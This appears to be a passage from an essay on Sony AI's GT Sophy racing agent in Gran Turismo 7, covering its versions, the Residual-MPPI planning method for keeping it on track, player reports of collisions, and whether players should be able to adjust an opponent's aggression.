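The first public version ran from February to the end of March 2023 in an event called Race Together, a name also used for the 2021 exhibitions. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) describes four pairings of car and track, each with beginner, intermediate and expert levels. In these races, the player faced four Sophy cars of differing performance and always had an advantage over them. Only a one-on-one mode gave both sides equal cars.

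Players soon worked out how the levels differed. In *Your Experiences With GT Sophy*, a forum thread that Theufcveteran started, one player reported that only the player's tyres changed between levels at the Tsukuba circuit. These went from soft to hard sports tyres as the level rose, while the Sophy cars always had comfort tyres, which grip less.

Unlike rubber-banding, this kind of advantage stays fixed during the race. It brings the cars together on the track but doesn't make the agent drive any more gently around the player. If the player was right about Tsukuba, a beginner on soft tyres raced the same policy as an expert on hard ones, so an agent that turned in too readily on a car alongside would do it to both.

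The same player complained that "The Sophy AI itself needs to be adjustable", not just the cars. Another replied that the event was a public test of how the agent behaved around other cars, which most people would never see if it raced at full speed.

### More cars, and a setting for pace

Version 2.0 became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, according to Sony AI. The researchers used SHAP analysis, which estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output, to find out which features of a car mattered. The drivetrain was one of the most important, while the car's weight did little to predict how it behaved in a race. They also gave the network a separate channel for the car's fixed characteristics.

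This growth made the agent's manners harder to check. Combining 340 cars, nine tracks and nine kinds of dry tyre gives more than 27,000 possibilities, and watching a single two-minute lap of each would take over 900 hours. In 2021, the committee and test drivers had only three tracks to cover. Sony AI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel, but didn't state in its account what they measured. Such tests can easily count collisions, but Sophy's designers had already found that it is hard for software to decide who caused one.

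In late 2024, at the world finals in Amsterdam, an experimental version let players direct a Sophy car during the race, much as a race engineer would. Patrick MacAlpine of Sony AI told GTPlanet that this version had five pace settings, each tied to how much the agent tried to conserve its tyres. The researchers had given the agent tyre wear and fuel as inputs and added penalties for both to its reward. They also changed the reward so that players could control aggression and overtaking.

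This design allows pace and manners to be adjusted separately, which a car advantage can't do. In principle, a player could ask for a slow opponent that fights for every corner or a fast one that keeps its distance.

Version 2.1 followed in March 2025. According to Sony AI (2025), players could now use the game's Custom Race mode to choose the agent's cars, one of 19 tracks, the number of laps, the cars' parts and tuning, and the rates of tyre wear and fuel use. Some of the Amsterdam work had therefore probably reached the game, but Sony AI lists no setting for aggression.

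### The Power Pack and Spec IV

Version 3.0 arrived in December 2025 as part of the Power Pack, a paid addition to the PlayStation 5 game. O'Carroll's *Game review* describes race weekends with practice, qualifying and a standing start. For each race, players chose a fast, middling or slow car, and the slow one earned more credits. DG-Edge's *Gran Turismo 7* describes three difficulty levels that paid 100, 110 or 120 per cent of the normal reward, which appear to correspond to the three cars. Nearly three years after Race Together, difficulty still seemed to depend mainly on the player's car.

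Polyphony Digital split its next big update, Spec IV, into two parts. It announced no change to Sophy for the October 2026 part. For December, Gran Turismo's *Announcing Free 'Spec IV' Major Update* (2026) promised "the next evolution" of the agent and a new Power Pack difficulty level for advanced players. Nelva's *Gran Turismo 7 Reveals Spec IV Part 2 Update and More* (2026) gives the release date as 10 December. TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026), which credits the news site GamingBolt, reports that Sophy 3.0 will no longer require the Power Pack and will support grid starts, wet tracks and more circuits.

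If so, the agent will soon face many players who get version 3.0 free and don't want the hard race that Power Pack buyers wanted.

The following table separates the changes that Sony AI has explained from descriptions of the agent's conduct that came without a method or figures.

| Version | Explained changes | Descriptions of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Race Together, 2023 | Weaker cars for the agent; a network that fits on the console | Races "competitively, but fairly" |
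| 2.0, 2023 | Separate channel for car characteristics; automated tests | "more interactive experience" |
| Amsterdam exhibition, 2024 | Inputs and penalties for tyres and fuel; reward changes to control aggression and overtaking | – |
| 2.1, 2025 | Support for tyre wear, fuel use and modified cars | "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament" |
| 3.0, 2025 | – | "most authentic AI racing behavior to date" |

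The Amsterdam version is the only one whose change in aggression has been explained, and the researchers would not say at the time whether that version would ever reach the game. The claims for versions 2.1 and 3.0 may well be true, since Sony AI knows how to change the relevant parts of the reward. But "greater levels of temperament" could describe a calmer driver or a moodier one, and nobody outside the companies can check the claim without collision rates or test drivers' verdicts.

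### Adding a preference to a finished policy

Changing a policy's behavior normally requires retraining it. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid retraining the original Sophy, which could stay stable on the game's simulated grass and drove across it. They wanted to keep the agent on the track without losing much speed, but had only the finished policy, not the value estimates behind it.

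Their method puts a planner between the policy and the car. The planner relies on a model, a network that predicts how the car will move after each action. Ten times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It runs Sophy's policy forward inside the model to find the actions that Sophy would take next.
2. It makes many copies of this sequence and changes each one at random, with slightly more steering here or less throttle there.
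3. It predicts where each altered sequence would take the car, and scores it.
4. It averages the sequences, with far more weight on those that scored well.
5. It sends the first action of this average to the car and starts again from the car's new position.

Apart from a small correction for the random changes, a sequence's score is the discounted sum, over its steps, of

new reward + ω log π(a | s)

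The new reward is a penalty that grows with the car's distance beyond the edge of the track. The other term, weighted by ω, favours actions that Sophy would probably have taken anyway.

Sophy's preferences can stand in for its original reward because of how it learned. Its training algorithm gave a bonus for randomness, which keeps an agent exploring. The best policy under such training satisfies

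α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected long-run total after action a, including the bonus, V depends only on the situation, and α sets the size of the bonus. An action that Sophy finds more probable is therefore one that it expects to earn more. This includes rewards that would come after the planner's short look ahead.

Here is an invented example with ω at 1, in which each sequence's weight in the average is proportional to e raised to its score:

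| Sequence | Sophy's log-probability | Off-track penalty | Score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the grass | −1 | −6 | −7 | 2% |
| Keep just inside the edge | −3 | 0 | −3 | 98% |
| Stop the car | −12 | 0 | −12 | Almost 0 |

Without Sophy's preferences, stopping would score the same as driving within the track limits, because a parked car never leaves the track. When Wang and colleagues removed the preference term, the planner could not complete a lap.

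The researchers tested the full method in Gran Turismo Sport and averaged the results over 30 laps. For comparison, they also used reinforcement learning to train a correction to Sophy's actions.

| Driver | Lap time | Off-course steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original Sophy | 117.8 s | 93 |
| Sophy with the planner | 123.3 s | 9 |
| Sophy with the planner, after 100 more laps of data | 122.9 s | 4 |
| Sophy with a correction trained over 80,000 laps | 130.0 s | 1 |

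The original agent spent about nine seconds of each lap off course, counting ten steps to the second. The improved planner cut this by 95 per cent but added 5.2 seconds to the lap, or about 4 per cent. Some loss was unavoidable because cutting across the grass saves time. Five seconds a lap would matter to a world champion, but the agent would still be well ahead of most customers. The trained correction was slightly better at keeping the agent on the track but made it 12 seconds slower than the original.

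Sony AI compares "as few as 100 laps" of data for the planner with 80,000 for the trained correction. This leaves out the roughly 2,000 laps used to train the planner's model. Including them brings the total to about 2,100 laps, which is still 97 per cent fewer than 80,000. After 2,000 laps of training, the correction could not get the car round the track.

Sony AI presents Residual-MPPI as research and doesn't say that Gran Turismo 7 uses it. The experiment used a PC with a powerful graphics card alongside the PlayStation. In the shipped game, the console would have to plan for every Sophy car in the race while also running the game.

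Sony AI also suggests that players could use the method to make the agent more conservative or suit it to their tastes. The Gran Turismo experiment tested the method only for keeping the car on the track, whose edges are fixed. To leave more room for a car alongside, the planner would also have to predict what its driver would do, and if the prediction were wrong, the agent could steer into that player.

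### What players and reviewers reported

Before the public release, a writer for GTPlanet drove two races against Sophy at the world finals in Monaco. The writer expected the agent to dive down the inside at the first corner, perhaps with a bump, but it stayed behind and passed later on a straight. In the second race, the writer trusted it to wait for a safe opportunity and so could defend hard at every corner, and was sad when a mistake ended the battle. The agent's restraint made closer racing possible, which is a better argument for etiquette than collision counts are.

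Reactions in Theufcveteran's thread were more mixed after the agent's public release. A self-described "very moderately skilled player" found it a huge improvement on the standard opponents because it kept up the pressure. Another player regularly dropped behind the fastest Sophy car and followed it through the traffic, and reported clean races with a lot of wheel-to-wheel driving. This player suspected that the agent could not cope with erratic drivers because its makers had calibrated it on experts. The suspicion is reasonable because experts had tested Sophy, although it hadn't learned from recordings of them.

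One player posted a video of two collisions about five seconds apart. Each time, the player was on the inside of a corner and a Sophy car turned in. The player thought the cars were "easily enough alongside" for any real-world rules to require leaving room. Some viewers agreed and said a human driver would have received a penalty. Others blamed the player for not using the room further inside, and said the car attempting the pass must avoid contact.

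Both sides appealed to real racing, but they disagreed about the facts and about who was responsible for avoiding a collision. One side thought that anyone who could avoid a collision had to, while the other put the responsibility on the overtaking driver. One critic also held the agent to a higher standard than a person. This critic wrote of the first collision, "For a human, it might be a questionable move", but regarded the same move by a program as a failure to check for collisions.

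Reviewers of version 3.0 described a rougher opponent and mostly enjoyed it. O'Carroll called it "challenging, aggressive and vindictive. Just like a human!" and listed this among the game's good points. DG-Edge's reviewer, who has the game's A+ driver rating and often places in the top 20 in the world, found it aggressive but uneven. It did well on tight circuits but could be timid on wide ones, braking too early and defending its position when nobody was attacking. In one race, the computer's cars pitted unnecessarily after the weather changed, which gave the reviewer an easy win.

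To be "vindictive", an agent would need some memory of the offence. The 2021 agent acted on the current positions and movements of nearby cars, which would not have identified the car that had hit it a lap earlier. Sony AI hasn't explained whether version 3.0 is different. O'Carroll saw the vindictiveness when a player raced poorly, and the poor driving itself may explain it. Someone who drives poorly brakes in odd places and leaves gaps that the agent tries to use, so contact becomes more likely even without a grudge. A developer could test for a grudge by starting the agent many times from the same position, with and without an earlier shove, and comparing what it did next.

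### What these reports can show

A review or a forum post with a video can show that something happened at least once, and the two collisions filmed in 2023 are worth investigating, whoever was to blame. But such reports can't show how often something happens, because people who had an uneventful race have little reason to post about it, while reviewers need something to say and tend to be keen, experienced players. GTPlanet's writer drove only two races, at an official event.

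The reports also describe different versions of Sophy in different conditions, so they don't establish that it went from polite in 2022 to aggressive by 2025. The early writer raced one Sophy car, the 2023 players started behind a spread-out field, and the Power Pack used standing starts. Cars that reach the first corner together will touch more often, even if the agent drives no more aggressively than before.

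Sony AI says players strongly supported its 2023 releases, but its announcement includes no survey results. A controlled study would be fairly simple to run. Beginners and experts could race the same agent at high and low aggression settings, in random order and without knowing which was which, as Tencent's testers did with their teammates. The researchers would record contacts, the time the player lost to each one, and a rating after each race. If beginners and experts preferred different settings, a single default would not suit both groups.

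### Why the same bump is worse for a beginner

The same contact is likely to harm a beginner more than an expert. Suppose that an expert who is tapped lightly in a corner loses half a second correcting the slide. A beginner corrects it less reliably, spins four times out of ten and loses ten seconds with each spin. The beginner then loses four seconds on average, eight times as much as the expert, so a penalty proportional to the harm would have to be eight times as large for hitting the beginner.

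Beginners also create more contact because they brake early and take unusual lines, so an agent tuned to race closely with experts will hit them more often and do more damage each time. Tuning the agent to be safe around beginners may make it leave so much room that an expert can drive straight through the gap. DG-Edge's reviewer already found version 3.0 timid and inefficient on some wide tracks.

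The format of the race matters too. In the Power Pack, a player can't restart a race that has gone wrong and, according to O'Carroll, has to begin the whole event again, including practice and qualifying. A shove at the last corner, a minor annoyance in a five-minute race, could then waste an evening. Even an expert might want politer opponents in that mode, at least on the last lap.

Polyphony Digital's latest plans vary what players do rather than how their opponents behave. In *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts* (2026), Kazunori Yamauchi, the company's president, describes a Family Mode for people with different levels of driving experience. Its tasks include parking in a marked space and driving an ambulance, according to TecStudio. The mode gives beginners something to enjoy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to race and is tired of being hit.

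### Should players choose their opponents' manners?

Letting players choose how aggressive their opponents are is easiest in a single-player race, because the other drivers are programs and a shove can spoil the race only for the person who picked the setting. Players differ in taste as well as skill. One member of the 2023 thread thought a few bumps from Sophy added "a human element". Forza's players already had a switch to limit aggression, although it could not satisfy all of them.

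The main argument for a common standard is that players move on from single-player races to racing other people online. Sony AI and Polyphony Digital have promoted Sophy as a way to learn, and GTPlanet recalls Yamauchi describing it as a teacher. Someone who practises against an agent that always gives way may learn to dive down the inside and expect the other driver to move. Online, the other driver is a person who never agreed to that and will probably hold their line. An agent on a rough setting could instead teach players that shoving is normal.

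Rewards complicate the choice further. If polite opponents are easier to beat and players earn the same credits for racing them, players who want credits will choose them whether or not they like them. If players earn less, as they did on the easiest setting in Forza Motorsport 5, beginners who choose polite opponents to avoid being rammed lose income. A developer could avoid both problems by tying credits to pace alone, but only if an agent's politeness had little effect on how hard it was to beat. That seems unlikely, since an agent that leaves more room is easier to pass.

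A sensible compromise is to set a minimum standard that players cannot switch off and let them adjust the rest. The agent would never ram a car from behind or turn in on one that was clearly alongside. Players could decide how much extra room it left, how readily it attempted a risky pass and whether it gave way when both drivers had a fair claim to the corner. The default could be generous for beginners and become less so as their driving improved. The FIA likewise keeps the same written standards for junior drivers but varies how tolerantly it applies them.

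This compromise needs a reliable way to enforce the minimum, and the 2023 video shows how much people disagree about what the minimum should be. It would still improve on a single undisclosed setting. A player who knew that the agent was supposed to leave one car's width could tell whether a collision was a fault in the agent or a reason to choose a different setting.

The choice gets harder when several people share the track with agents. A parent might enjoy hard racing while a child needs plenty of room. The agents could use the gentlest setting anyone had chosen, but that would bore the parent. They could instead leave each player a different amount of room, but then the child would find it easier to overtake, and a parent who lost might reasonably call the race unequal.
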